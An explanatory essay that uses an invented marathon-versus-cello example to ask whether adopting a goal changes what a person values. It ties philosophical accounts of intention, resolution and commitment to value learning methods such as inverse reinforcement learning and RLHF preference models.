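# When adopting a goal changes what a person values, and what value learners should infer

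## What it means to adopt a goal, and how machines infer values

A person adopts a goal by choosing an outcome, such as finishing a marathon or a degree, and holding it fixed while they pursue it. They plan around the goal, turn down things that compete with it, and take pleasure in progress they would otherwise not have noticed. It is less clear whether they have also come to value something new. Philosophers have approached that question by studying intention and commitment, and psychologists by running experiments on how people set and pursue goals. The question is now a practical one in artificial intelligence too, because value learners, systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements, have to interpret behaviour that a goal has shaped.

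In an invented example, Lena wants to learn the cello and run a marathon, but she only has enough free evenings for one. In January both appeal to her equally, as far as she can tell. She picks the marathon, mostly because she has to pick something, and enters an October race. In April a neighbour offers to lend her a cello for free, with a year of free lessons. That offer would probably have persuaded her to choose the cello in January, but now she declines it and keeps training for the marathon.

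The simplest explanation is that Lena preferred running all along. In January she sincerely believed her options were tied, but she was wrong, and her refusal reveals a preference she had before she chose.

Another possibility is that she values the cello just as much as before but isn't reconsidering her choice. If she compared the two afresh, she might well say yes to the neighbour. We can call this filtering, because she ignores alternatives while she holds the goal, though they are still worth as much to her.

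Or the goal has made running more rewarding for the time being. A 25-kilometre run that goes to plan now counts as progress towards the October race, so it pleases her more than it would please someone with no race to train for. This extra reward is a goal bonus. It exists only because she has adopted the goal, and it disappears when she finishes the race or drops it.

Finally, Lena's standing values, the things she cares about whatever goal she is pursuing, may have changed. Three months of early mornings and club runs could have turned her into someone who loves running. The commitment itself could also have changed her values, if binding oneself to a project is enough to give it a weight it did not have before. The effect of experience is hard to classify, because it may only have taught Lena how much she was always going to like running, which would look to an observer much like a change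 in her tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models roughly this kind of learner, who acts poorly at first, as measured by a reward that never changes, and improves with learning.

### Desire, preference, goal, intention and value

A desire is a pull towards something. Lena has two of them in January, and they conflict only because her week is short.

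The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". By her own account, Lena has no preference in January. She may find the options equally good, in which case any small improvement to one should decide the choice. Or they may be on a par, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for options that a person can compare although neither is better and they are not equally good. With parity, a small improvement to one option does not decide the choice. If running and the cello were exactly equal, the free instrument makes the cello better by Lena's January measure. Her refusal in April is then a case of goal persistence, which means staying with an adopted goal after another option has become better by the measure used before adopting it. If they were on a par, the free cello may leave them on a par, and her refusal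 then needs no special explanation.

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines goals as representations of future states that an agent is motivated to realise. In the paper's example, two skiers are on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. Because their goals differ, they perceive the scene differently, consider different moves and find different outcomes rewarding.

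An intention is a settled plan to do something. Michael Bratman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out, argues that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. People tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they use it in further reasoning. For example, Lena takes it as given that she is running in October and works out when to do her long runs. Ordinary people also seem to distinguish intentions from desires. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that they do so by type of content, function in reasoning and degree of commitment.

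Donald Davidson's later view comes close to saying that a person who forms an intention has ranked that option first, since he identified an intention with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose while knowing that neither option is best. Weakening the judgement to "no less desirable than the alternatives" does not solve the problem, because Lena could judge this of both the marathon and the cello, and would then count as intending both while knowing that she can do only one. Bratman's objection looks right for her case, and if so, a choice does not prove a preference. Much of machine learning starts from the opposite assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as having taken from economics the idea of revealed preference, which holds that people's preferences can be inferred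 more or less directly from their choices.

Values are harder to define than any of these. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that they cannot be defined as preferences. The standard formalism treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a decision. It cannot represent an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it, or explain how values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not fundamental. Lena's preference for running on a wet Tuesday in April might come from a lifelong love of being outdoors or from a date in October, and the preference alone does not show which.

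All four explanations answer a psychological question about what moves Lena, which is different from the question of what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are those for which someone acts. Suppose Lena says no because she mistakenly thinks the lessons clash with her running club. The supposed clash is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of refusing. The free year of lessons does count in favour of accepting, even if she never thinks about it. So even a full account of why she refused may not show whether she chose well.

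### Reward functions and the choice rule

AI researchers usually describe what someone like Lena wants with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. The reward function is one part of a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a person or machine making a series of decisions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the standard definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and the reward function. For Lena, a state might record her fitness, the day of the week and whether there is a cello in the flat. Her actions might include running, practising and resting. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, such as the chance that a hard week ends in a sore knee. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past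 that affects what happens next.

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns the most total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. IRL works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

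To reason backwards from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one relies on a quantity called $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from that state on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A run in the rain can have a low $r$ but a high $Q$ if it tends to lead to states with a high $V$.

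The choice rule then makes the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions $a'$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity they always take the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this rule, which the field calls Boltzmann rationality, is the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and AI alignment. (Economists use the same formula, but Rawat and Rust write it with a noise scale $\sigma$, which is $1/\beta$ here, and keep the letter $\beta$ for the discount factor.)

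Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $\beta = 1$ and that, for Lena, the cello with the neighbour's offer has a $Q$ of 11. If running still has a $Q$ of 10, the rule gives her a 27% chance of declining, so a single refusal could easily be noise. The probability of her refusing ten similar offers in a row would be about two in a million. A learner that sees her decline 95% of such offers will estimate the $Q$ of running at about 14.

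But all four explanations can produce that 95%. The table gives the $Q$ of running under each, with the cello offer fixed at 11.

| Explanation | January | While training | After the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred running all along | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Filtering | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Goal bonus | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Changed standing values | 10 | 14 | 14 |

In the filtering row, Lena seriously considers only about one offer in fifteen. She weighs that one by the ordinary rule and declines the rest automatically, so she again refuses 95% of offers, even though what things are worth to her hasn't changed. A learner therefore cannot use refusals during training to distinguish the explanations, however many it collects. This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether the available data could in principle distinguish competing explanations.

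IRL has such problems even without adopted goals. Taking logarithms of the choice rule shows that behaviour reveals only $\beta$ times the difference between two $Q$ values, so a gap of 3 with $\beta = 1$ looks the same as a gap of 1.5 with $\beta = 2$. Rawat and Rust also point out that a trivial reward function, the logarithm of the probability of each action a person takes, always fits that person's behaviour perfectly. This function rewards Lena for what she already does, and its predictions can fail when her circumstances change.

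The meaning of the noise also matters. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, and their choices look random only because they know things that the observer does not. In the earliest IRL method to use the rule, the randomness is error. Both versions normally treat the noise in one decision as independent of the noise in the next, but a goal pushes Lena's choices in the same direction from January to October.

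### Comparisons between pairs

Builders of language models mostly learn from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a preference model (in this setting they usually call it a reward model) on those picks, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score highly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The full procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its core is the Bradley-Terry formula:

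$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the model's scores for the two responses to that prompt. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match how often people preferred each response in the data. The formula is the choice rule again, with two options, $\beta = 1$, and scores in place of $Q$ values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep $\beta$ in the formula and lower it for comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably distorted.

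*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C; a single number captures each response; only the difference between two scores matters; and each comparison is independent of the others. It also acknowledges that real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose Lena compares two plans for her spring, one built around running and one around the cello. In January she picks each plan half the time, and in April she picks running 19 times out of 20. The formula has no term for the date or her goal at the time, so these can affect its result only if someone has written them into the prompt.

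### Why the reward function usually stays fixed

Carroll and colleagues observe that existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences with a single, static reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), for example, explicitly defines what a human wants as a set of "static reward parameters" that the human knows from the start and the robot has to work out while helping them.

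There are decent reasons to assume a fixed reward. A learner has to pool many observations, and they are all evidence about the same reward only if it doesn't change. If the reward could be different at every step, any behaviour would fit. A system that will act on what it has learned also needs one quantity to maximise. Finally, the field inherited mathematics about a single ordering of outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that an ordering which obeys certain axioms has a utility function to represent it, but doesn't address how the ordering might change over time.

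A fixed reward function can account for Lena's goal if we add "is training for a marathon" to the state, so that the reward for running can depend on whether she is in training. This may well predict her better. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar approach and argue that it does not solve the normative problem, because someone still has to decide whether the system should follow Lena's evaluations in January or her evaluations during training. A commenter raised a similar worry about *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning a utility function that captures what humans care about. The commenter objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent function to learn.

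The four explanations predict the same refusals in April, but they call for different behaviour from an assistant. If Lena preferred running all along, the assistant can stop mentioning cellos and start looking up next year's races. If she is filtering, the cello offer is still worth more to her than running is, but the assistant should mostly leave her alone until October, since not having to decide again is part of what she gained by deciding. It should keep the neighbour's number, and it might interrupt her for a much better offer. If she has a goal bonus, the assistant should help her train now, but it should not enter her for a second marathon just because she is enjoying running in April. If her standing values have changed, an assistant that keeps steering her back towards January's tie is relying on outdated information about what she values.

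Even the right diagnosis may not determine what to do. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health, and later asks it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant may already know what Alice wants on each day. It still has to put one request above the other, and estimating her reward function on each day more accurately would not settle which.

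## How intentions guide later choices, and whether they add reasons

Lena may be declining the cello simply because she has a plan. Bratman's planning theory is the best-known philosophical account of how a plan could have that effect. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) points out that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several equally attractive options, as Lena did in January. Her plan explains why she now spends her evenings running, since her desires in January did not favor either option. Bratman thinks it is a mistake to try to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs.

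### What a plan does

Bratman (1987) set out the full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where intentions are elements of partial plans. Lena's plan in January is partial because it contains little more than a race and a date. She does not know which shoes she will wear or how she will get to the start, and trying to work it all out nine months ahead would waste her time.

She now has to work out the missing parts. She has to be able to cover 42 kilometres by October, so she needs to decide how to get fit. If she settles on four runs a week, she then has to choose which evenings and find someone else to walk the dog on Thursdays. None of these questions came up before she entered the race, although she liked running just as much.

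The plan also narrows the options Lena considers. A Thursday cello lesson clashes with her Thursday run, so as long as the run stays in the plan, she doesn't weigh the lesson against it. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) describes earlier plans as filtering the solutions to later problems. Such filtering could explain why she turns the neighbour down.

Intentions can guide later choices only if they are stable. A person tends to keep an intention until something gives them cause to reconsider it, and when the time comes to act, it controls what they do. Even so, someone who merely intends to stay put can still change her mind. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) contrasts this with a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove so that she can't answer the door. She may struggle against the cuffs the whole time, and she can't get free even if she realises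 that she has made a big mistake.

On Bratman's account, planning has two main benefits. First, it saves deliberation, which matters to creatures with limited time and attention. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours and so doesn't need to think about films, the gym or a shift at the restaurant where she used to work. Second, planning helps people coordinate with others and with their later selves. Lena's sister can book a hotel near the finish because Lena will still be running in October, and Lena can put up with a dull month of slow running in February because she expects to build on it in May.

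Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, distinguishes two ways of relying on an intention. Lena plans towards the race when she trains for it. She plans from the race when she assumes she will run it and arranges other things on that basis, such as a week off work afterwards. A less confident runner might train just as hard but not book the week off.

### Consistency and means-end coherence

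A plan is little use for coordination if its parts can't all be carried out, so Bratman holds intentions to a standard that does not apply to desires. Intentions are weakly consistent if they could all fit into one plan without contradiction, and strongly consistent if that plan also fits the person's beliefs. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Likewise, Lena can go on wanting the cello all year, but she can't sensibly intend to run and to take a lesson at the same hour.

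This standard doesn't apply to everything people try to do. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but hitting either one earns a reward, so it makes sense to try for both. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, he would irrationally have two intentions he knows are incompatible. He seems reasonable, so people must be able to aim at something without intending it.

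Under the other norm, means-end coherence, someone who intends an end and believes that it requires a certain step should either intend the step or give up the end. Neither this norm nor consistency would stop Lena from switching to the cello in April, provided she really gave up the marathon. To explain why she stays with the marathon, Bratman needs a further norm, stability over time.

### When to reconsider

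If people reconsidered their plans at every opportunity, planning would save them nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Lena encounters ten attractive alternatives before October. She loses 1 unit in time and worry by thinking one through properly, and one of the ten would be worth 5 units more to her than running. If she thinks through all ten, she loses 10 units and gains 5, so she would be 5 units better off ignoring them all.

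But suppose the neighbour's cello is the one good offer, and Lena strongly suspects that it is. This time, reconsidering would lose her 1 and gain her 5. According to Millgram, cases like this led Bratman to look for a further defence of planning. Critics accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship" for keeping to a generally useful rule even when they knew breaking it would do more good. Someone who sticks to a plan only because doing so is usually better is open to the same criticism.

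Relevant new information is the clearest ground for reconsidering. For harder cases, Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions* suggests a rule of thumb that people should not reconsider a resolution when the prompt is exactly what they made it to guard against. Someone who resolved to watch one episode of a series shouldn't reopen the question because the episode ended on a cliffhanger, but she may if she learns that she was wrong about how soon her work is due. Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) warns against too much rigidity, using an example close to Lena's case, in which athletes who follow a training plan obsessively are likely to end up injured or burnt out.

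By these standards, Lena has a decent case for at least thinking about the cello. The offer of a free cello is new information, and she didn't enter the race to protect herself from such offers. The stability of her intention may explain why she doesn't think about the cello, but it doesn't show that she is right not to.

### Resolutions and passing temptations

Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls an intention a resolution if part of its function is to defeat inclinations that the person fears having later. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals more is fickle. Someone who resolved to work this evening and gives in to the temptations she foresaw is weak-willed, at least if it was unreasonable to give in. Holton also recognizes that keeping a resolution can be unreasonable. A person who resolves to go two days without water,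 just to see what it feels like, and won't drink when the thirst turns out far worse than expected, is being stubborn.

Temptation is hard to resist partly because it can change what people think best as well as what they want. Bruxvoort quotes Bratman's case of Ann, who before dinner prefers one beer and a good book to an evening of more beer and no book. After the first beer, she briefly prefers to have a second. A review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* notes that people who abandon a resolution have often changed their judgement by then, so they are not acting against what they now think best. Their current judgement can't help them resist, because it favours giving in.

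Holton thinks that people keep their resolutions by not reconsidering them. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which means suspending it while thinking the matter through again, from revising it, which means changing it. Under strong temptation, reconsidering easily turns into revising. People can instead rehearse the resolution, reminding themselves of it and perhaps of their reasons for it, without putting it in doubt.

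Holton cites as evidence Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell and get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting than children who couldn't. Those who held out did so mainly by distracting themselves. They sang, covered their eyes or, in one case, took a nap, and from time to time they quietly repeated that they were waiting for two cookies. This fits Holton's account, but it would also fit a simpler one, that seeing a cookie makes a child want it more.

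If Holton is right, people do not always act on their strongest desire, even when they act deliberately. They can act on an intention after the desire that led to it has gone. This complicates value learning, because the usual choice rule treats any departure from the option with the highest $Q$ as noise.

Alida Liberman doubts that resolutions can do this job. In his book, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. She proposes replacing it with a desire not to reconsider. Bruxvoort replies that this desire is vulnerable too, because a fresh doughnut that overwhelms the wish to avoid doughnuts may also overwhelm the wish to keep the resolution. Bruxvoort thinks the most rational way to resist temptation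 is to become a person who doesn't feel it. For Lena, that could mean changing her standing values.

The idea of a resolution applies better to wet Tuesdays, when Lena wants to stay at home, than to the cello offer. She could foresee in January that she would sometimes want to stay at home, and she could resolve not to give in. But the cello offer is a lasting change in her options, and her interest in it is not a passing mood.

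### The bootstrapping objection

Nothing so far requires Lena's decision to count in favour of running. It may seem natural to add that it does, so that having decided to run is one more reason to run. The main argument against this is the bootstrapping objection. Cullity's version, with invented strengths for the reasons, goes as follows:

1. A man believes that a drug will cure him. In fact it will only give him a headache, so he has a reason of strength 2 not to take it and no reason to take it.
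2. Because of his false belief, he decides to take the drug.
3. Suppose that deciding to do something always gives a person a reason of strength 3 to do it.
4. He now has more reason to take the drug than not to. His belief that he should take it was false before he decided, and his mistaken decision has made it true.

Cullity doesn't see how the man's decision to take the drug could add to the reasons for taking it and so make taking it right. The reasons for and against deciding to take the drug are the same as those for and against taking it, and the decision was the wrong response to them. Supposing that decisions give only weak reasons doesn't help, because one can always imagine a drug with a milder side effect.

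Broome (2005) argues in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that people can't give themselves a reason to pursue a pointless, stupid or harmful end just by adopting it. Cullity thinks it is also a problem to say that good decisions add reasons. If Lena had good grounds for choosing the marathon, those grounds already count in favour of running it, and counting her decision as well looks like counting them twice.

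Even so, something like bootstrapping is hard to avoid. Holton describes a young, fit smoker who would do well to give up soon, though today's cigarette will do her little harm. Smoking it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop today, but forgoing it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to stop next week. The difference appears to come entirely from her resolution. This may be because breaking a resolution weakens her willpower and her confidence in it, but Holton admits that this harm won't always be large enough to explain the difference. He relies instead on the distinction between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. As Bruxvoort explains his view, a resolution entrenches the earlier decision without generating a new reason.

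### Coherence without new reasons

The objection leaves a puzzle. If Lena intends to run, believes that she must register by Friday and still doesn't intend to register, something has gone wrong with her thinking. How can that be, if her intention gives her no reason to register? Broome's answer is that rationality requires coherence among her attitudes. Simplified, the requirement is:

Rationality requires that if Lena intends an end and believes that some means is necessary to it, then she intends the means.

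The requirement applies to everything inside the brackets, so Lena can satisfy it by intending to register or by giving up the race. The full version adds the condition that she believes the means will come about only if she intends it. In Broome's example, the Queen intends to catch a ten o'clock plane and has to be awake at six to do so. If she is getting up at five anyway to feed the corgis, she can be rational without intending to be awake at six.

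Broome denies that this requirement gives Lena a reason for the means. Even if she has a reason (to register if she intends to run), and she does intend to run, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to register. The same inference fails with "necessarily". It is necessarily true that if Lena is a marathon runner, she is a runner. But even if she is a marathon runner, she isn't necessarily a runner, since she might never have taken up running. So the man who decides to take the useless drug may be incoherent if he doesn't intend to open the bottle, but he still has no reason to open it and would do better to drop the decision.

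Broome is less sure whether people have a reason to be coherent. His earlier work implied that they do, which he later attributed to carelessness. In 2005 he was agnostic, and in Broome (2007) he reached a sceptical conclusion because he had found no satisfactory argument that rational requirements give people reasons. Joseph Raz argues that people have reason to be rational agents in general, because of what it lets them achieve, but may have no reason to satisfy a particular requirement on a particular occasion.

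Cullity agrees that rationality imposes requirements of this kind, but thinks Broome's misses many cases. Someone might intend to become an opera singer, know that this requires singing lessons, and never intend to take any. If she never believes that she must form that intention now, she never breaks Broome's rule. Cullity proposes a requirement that covers a period of time. Roughly, suppose a person keeps an end throughout the period and believes throughout that she must settle on a suitable means by some date. If she comes to believe that the date has arrived, she should by then intend a means she believes suitable. A suitable means is one that would achieve the end without frustrating her other intended ends.

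None of these requirements obliges Lena to keep her intention to run the marathon. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) allows a person to repudiate an intention without a reason. He applies this to choices between incommensurable values, where no reason settles which option is correct. On this view, Lena may deliberately give up the race for the cello, but she makes a mistake if she drifts away from her training while still intending to run.

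### Arguments that intentions can give reasons

Bratman helped to make the bootstrapping objection standard, but his later work gives intentions a larger role. *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* argues that self-governance normally gives people a reason to be consistent and coherent in the particular case. If Lena intends to run but refuses to take the necessary steps, there is no clear answer to where she stands on running, so she isn't governing that part of her life. If she has reason to govern herself, she has reason to avoid this. Her intention can then sometimes give her a reason to take the means, but that reason also depends on the value of governing her own life. Bratman thinks self-governance over time supports "a modest plan conservatism", which gives some weight to staying with earlier plans.

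Millgram doubts that people care enough about self-governance to support the argument. Many long for passions they can't control, and many take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. His example of a battalion commander acting on orders is harder to answer. If the commander neglects the necessary means, he seems irrational in the same way as anyone else, even though others set his goals. The same explanation should presumably cover both him and Lena.

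Sun goes further and argues that resolutions give reasons much as promises do. A promise of a lift from the airport lets the traveller plan the rest of the day, and a resolution to do yoga at six in the morning lets a person form expectations about herself. When she wakes up tired and grumpy, the fact that she told herself she would do it seems a perfectly reasonable answer to why she is getting up. Bales and Handfield (2021) also argue that resolutions provide reasons. The comparison with promises seems weakest when it comes to cancelling them, because a driver usually can't cancel a promise to a traveller on his own, but Lena can cancel a resolution whenever she likes.

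*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) takes a different approach by reconsidering what a reason for a means is a reason to do. It argues that the correct principle is to take the means to an eligible end for the sake of that end, so the means is not a separate act that gains an extra reason. On this approach, Lena's reason to run 25 kilometres on Sunday is a reason to train for the marathon by doing that run, and it depends on the marathon being an eligible end.

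Intentions can also matter indirectly. Mintoff discusses three possibilities that Bratman considered but did not endorse as general explanations. Lena might want to be a person who sticks to her decisions. She might treat her intention as evidence that she will run, and plan accordingly. Or she might treat it as evidence that running is the better choice. That would be a poor inference in her case, since she picked the marathon mostly because she had to pick something.

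### How acting on a plan changes the facts

Acting on a decision can change the facts in ways that give a person new reasons, and this involves no bootstrapping. Cullity imagines standing in a supermarket queue and noticing that the toothpaste in his basket costs five cents more than a better brand. He should have picked the other one, but it may no longer be worth going back. His earlier choice put him in the queue, but his reason to stay is the trouble of leaving it.

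Lena's training could have a similar effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finishing the marathon is worth 19 units to her and each month of training is worth −1.

| | January | April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of finishing the marathon | 19 | 19 |
| Cost of the training still to do | 9 | 6 |
| Marathon, after that cost | 10 | 13 |
| Cello | 10 | 11, with the neighbour's offer |

If the neighbour had come in January, the cello would have been the better choice, by 11 to 10. In April running is better, by 13 to 11, although Lena values finishing and dislikes training exactly as much as before. The three months she has already put in matter because she doesn't have to repeat them. They are not themselves a reason to go on, since she can't get them back either way. Her refusal isn't goal persistence, because running is the better option by the same measure she used in January.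 A learner could explain her refusal with a fixed reward function, as long as the state recorded how much training she had done.

Other people's reliance can change the facts too. If a friend from the running club has arranged her own training around Lena's and paid for a shared room, Lena has a reason not to let her down, even if she regrets entering the race. Cullity adds that a group's decision can give its members a reason of fairness to respect it, even when they chose badly. If Lena's club voted for the worse of two autumn races, she could still have reason to go along with the vote because the procedure was fair.

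Choosing between options when neither is better is a special case. Cullity imagines choosing between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania. He picks Tasmania, and the next day a friend offers him some spare maps. He now has a reason to take a map of Tasmania but no reason to take one of Melbourne. Before he chose, he had sufficient reason to go to either place and decisive reason not to go to both. If he is going to carry out his decision, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne as well, although Melbourne is just as attractive as it was. Lena's choice could work the same way if the marathon and the cello were on a par and still are. The argument doesn't extend so easily if the neighbour's offer has made the cello better.

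So Lena could turn down the neighbour's offer without caring more about running, or less about the cello, than she did in January. She might not have weighed the offer at all, because she had already committed her evenings to running, or she might have weighed it and found that the marathon was now the better choice, with three months of training done and a friend relying on her. Her refusal alone is not evidence of a closer link between what people commit to and what they value, although Ruth Chang's account of commitment and Bratman's account of valuing allow for one.

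Lena's choices without the plan would be more informative. Suppose the organisers cancel the race in May and her friend gives up running. Lena is still fit, so another marathon would take less effort than it would have in January, and she might reasonably choose one for that reason. But if no other race suited her and she still turned down the cello to go running on Thursdays, it would start to look as though she had come to care more about running.

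## Whether commitments partly make up a person's values

Lena's plan and her months of training can explain why she turns down the cello, even if her values haven't changed. Some philosophers think a commitment can do more than explain such choices. Ruth Chang argues that people can create reasons by an act of will. Michael Bratman treats valuing something as a kind of policy. Harry Frankfurt holds that caring about something makes it important to a person, and Joseph Raz holds that a person's goals partly determine what it is for their life to go well.

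These claims are about different things. Lena could gain a new reason to run without starting to care about running, and finishing the race could make her life go better even if her tastes stayed the same.

### Options on a par

Chang's account depends on the idea of parity. The usual case for it starts with the small-improvement argument, which for Lena goes as follows:

1. In January, neither the marathon nor the cello is better than the other.
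2. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better option.
3. A slightly nicer bow would improve the cello, but it would not make the cello better than the marathon.
4. So they were not equally good.

Chang argues that people can find neither of two options better even when they have almost nothing left to learn about them, so Lena's need not be a case where one option was better and she couldn't tell. For example, someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may prefer neither, and may still have no preference when offered a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea.

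The argument shows at most that the options are not equal, and they might be incomparable. Chang replies by starting with a much worse option, a cello with two strings and a teacher who never turns up. The marathon is clearly better than that, so the two are comparable. The cello option then improves in tiny steps until it is as good as the one Lena considered in January. Chang thinks no step so small could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so the January pair must be comparable too. There is fair reason to be wary of this argument, because it looks a lot like the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion. John Broome has argued that these cases show only that "better than" is vague.

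A small model makes parity easier to work with. It follows an idea of the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that two options are on a par when a person may reasonably prefer either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marathon contributes 10 to the physical side of Lena's life and the cello contributes 10 to the musical side. If $w$ is the weight she puts on the physical side, then

$$V(\text{marathon}) = 10w, \qquad V(\text{cello}) = 10(1-w).$$

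Suppose also that any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. One option is better only if it wins at every reasonable weight.

| What the cello contributes | Marathon against cello at $w = 0.4$ | Marathon against cello at $w = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, as in January | 4 against 6 | 6 against 4 |
| 11, with the neighbour's offer | 4 against 6.6 | 6 against 4.4 |
| 16, with a far better offer | 4 against 9.6 | 6 against 6.4 |

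The neighbour's offer improves the cello without making it better than the marathon, as the small-improvement argument requires. An offer worth 16 does make it better, because it wins even at the weight most favourable to running. (Chang would not accept the model as an analysis. She takes parity to be a fourth basic relation alongside better, worse and equal, and not a disagreement between weights.)

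### Creating a reason by an act of will

If Lena's reasons leave the two options on a par, she can give herself more reason to choose one by committing to it, according to Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013). In the main example, a woman has been dating Harry without committing to him. He is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight, and she regards the bedpan as the nurses' problem. After she commits to him, she can see the full bedpan as a reason, even an urgent one, to empty it herself. Her view of his need for a kidney, or for the last $50 of a Broadway ticket, can change in the same way. Chang intends the account to cover personal projects too, such as writing a book or learning the piano.

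Chang uses "commitment" to mean something narrower than binding oneself in general. These commitments are internal, unlike promises, which someone else must know about and usually rely on. A person can make such a commitment alone in her living room, to a film star who has never heard of her. Schaab (2019) describes this sort of commitment as being dedicated to something, such as a career in philosophy.

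Chang works out what a commitment is mostly by ruling out alternatives. It can't be a belief that Harry or the relationship is special, because people can't decide to believe things. Also, two exact duplicates with the same evidence could both be rational even if only one commits to her Harry, but the same evidence should not rationally support belief in one and no belief in the other. A commitment isn't a desire either, because an unhappy wife may have no desire to be with her husband and still be committed to him. An intention is a better candidate, since people can decide to form one, but according to the bootstrapping objection, intending to give Harry a kidney doesn't give someone a reason to do it.

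Chang thinks the remaining possibility is a distinct act of will, in which a person wills that something be a reason. This resembles making up a word. A lecturer who wants a short term for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can stipulate that "glig" has that meaning, and it then has that meaning for her. Someone who commits to Harry similarly stipulates that his needs are reasons for her. Chang calls these reasons "voluntarist" and calls the reasons people have independently of their will "given".

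This power works only where given reasons run out, either because the options are on a par or because one is better but not by any definite amount. It can never make the worse option the one a person has most reason to choose. Chang imagines a cancer researcher close to a vaccine, who has most reason to keep both kidneys because the anaesthetic would dull her thinking. Committing to Harry gives her some reason to donate one, which narrows the gap, but she still ought to keep both.

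So a commitment to running could give Lena most reason to decline the neighbour's offer at 11, where the options are on a par, but not an offer at 16. The account also doesn't help her if her January options were exactly equal, because Chang thinks there are good grounds for excluding exact ties.

Lena, who had to pick something, also may not have committed to anything in this sense. Chang distinguishes being committed to a legal career from drifting into one because everybody in the family is a lawyer, and filling in a race entry could be closer to drifting. Chang's test is how things strike the person. If a wet Tuesday with a run in the diary strikes Lena as giving her a reason to go out, that is weak evidence of a commitment, since a person merely following a plan, or looking forward to ticking off a session, might describe Tuesday in the same words.

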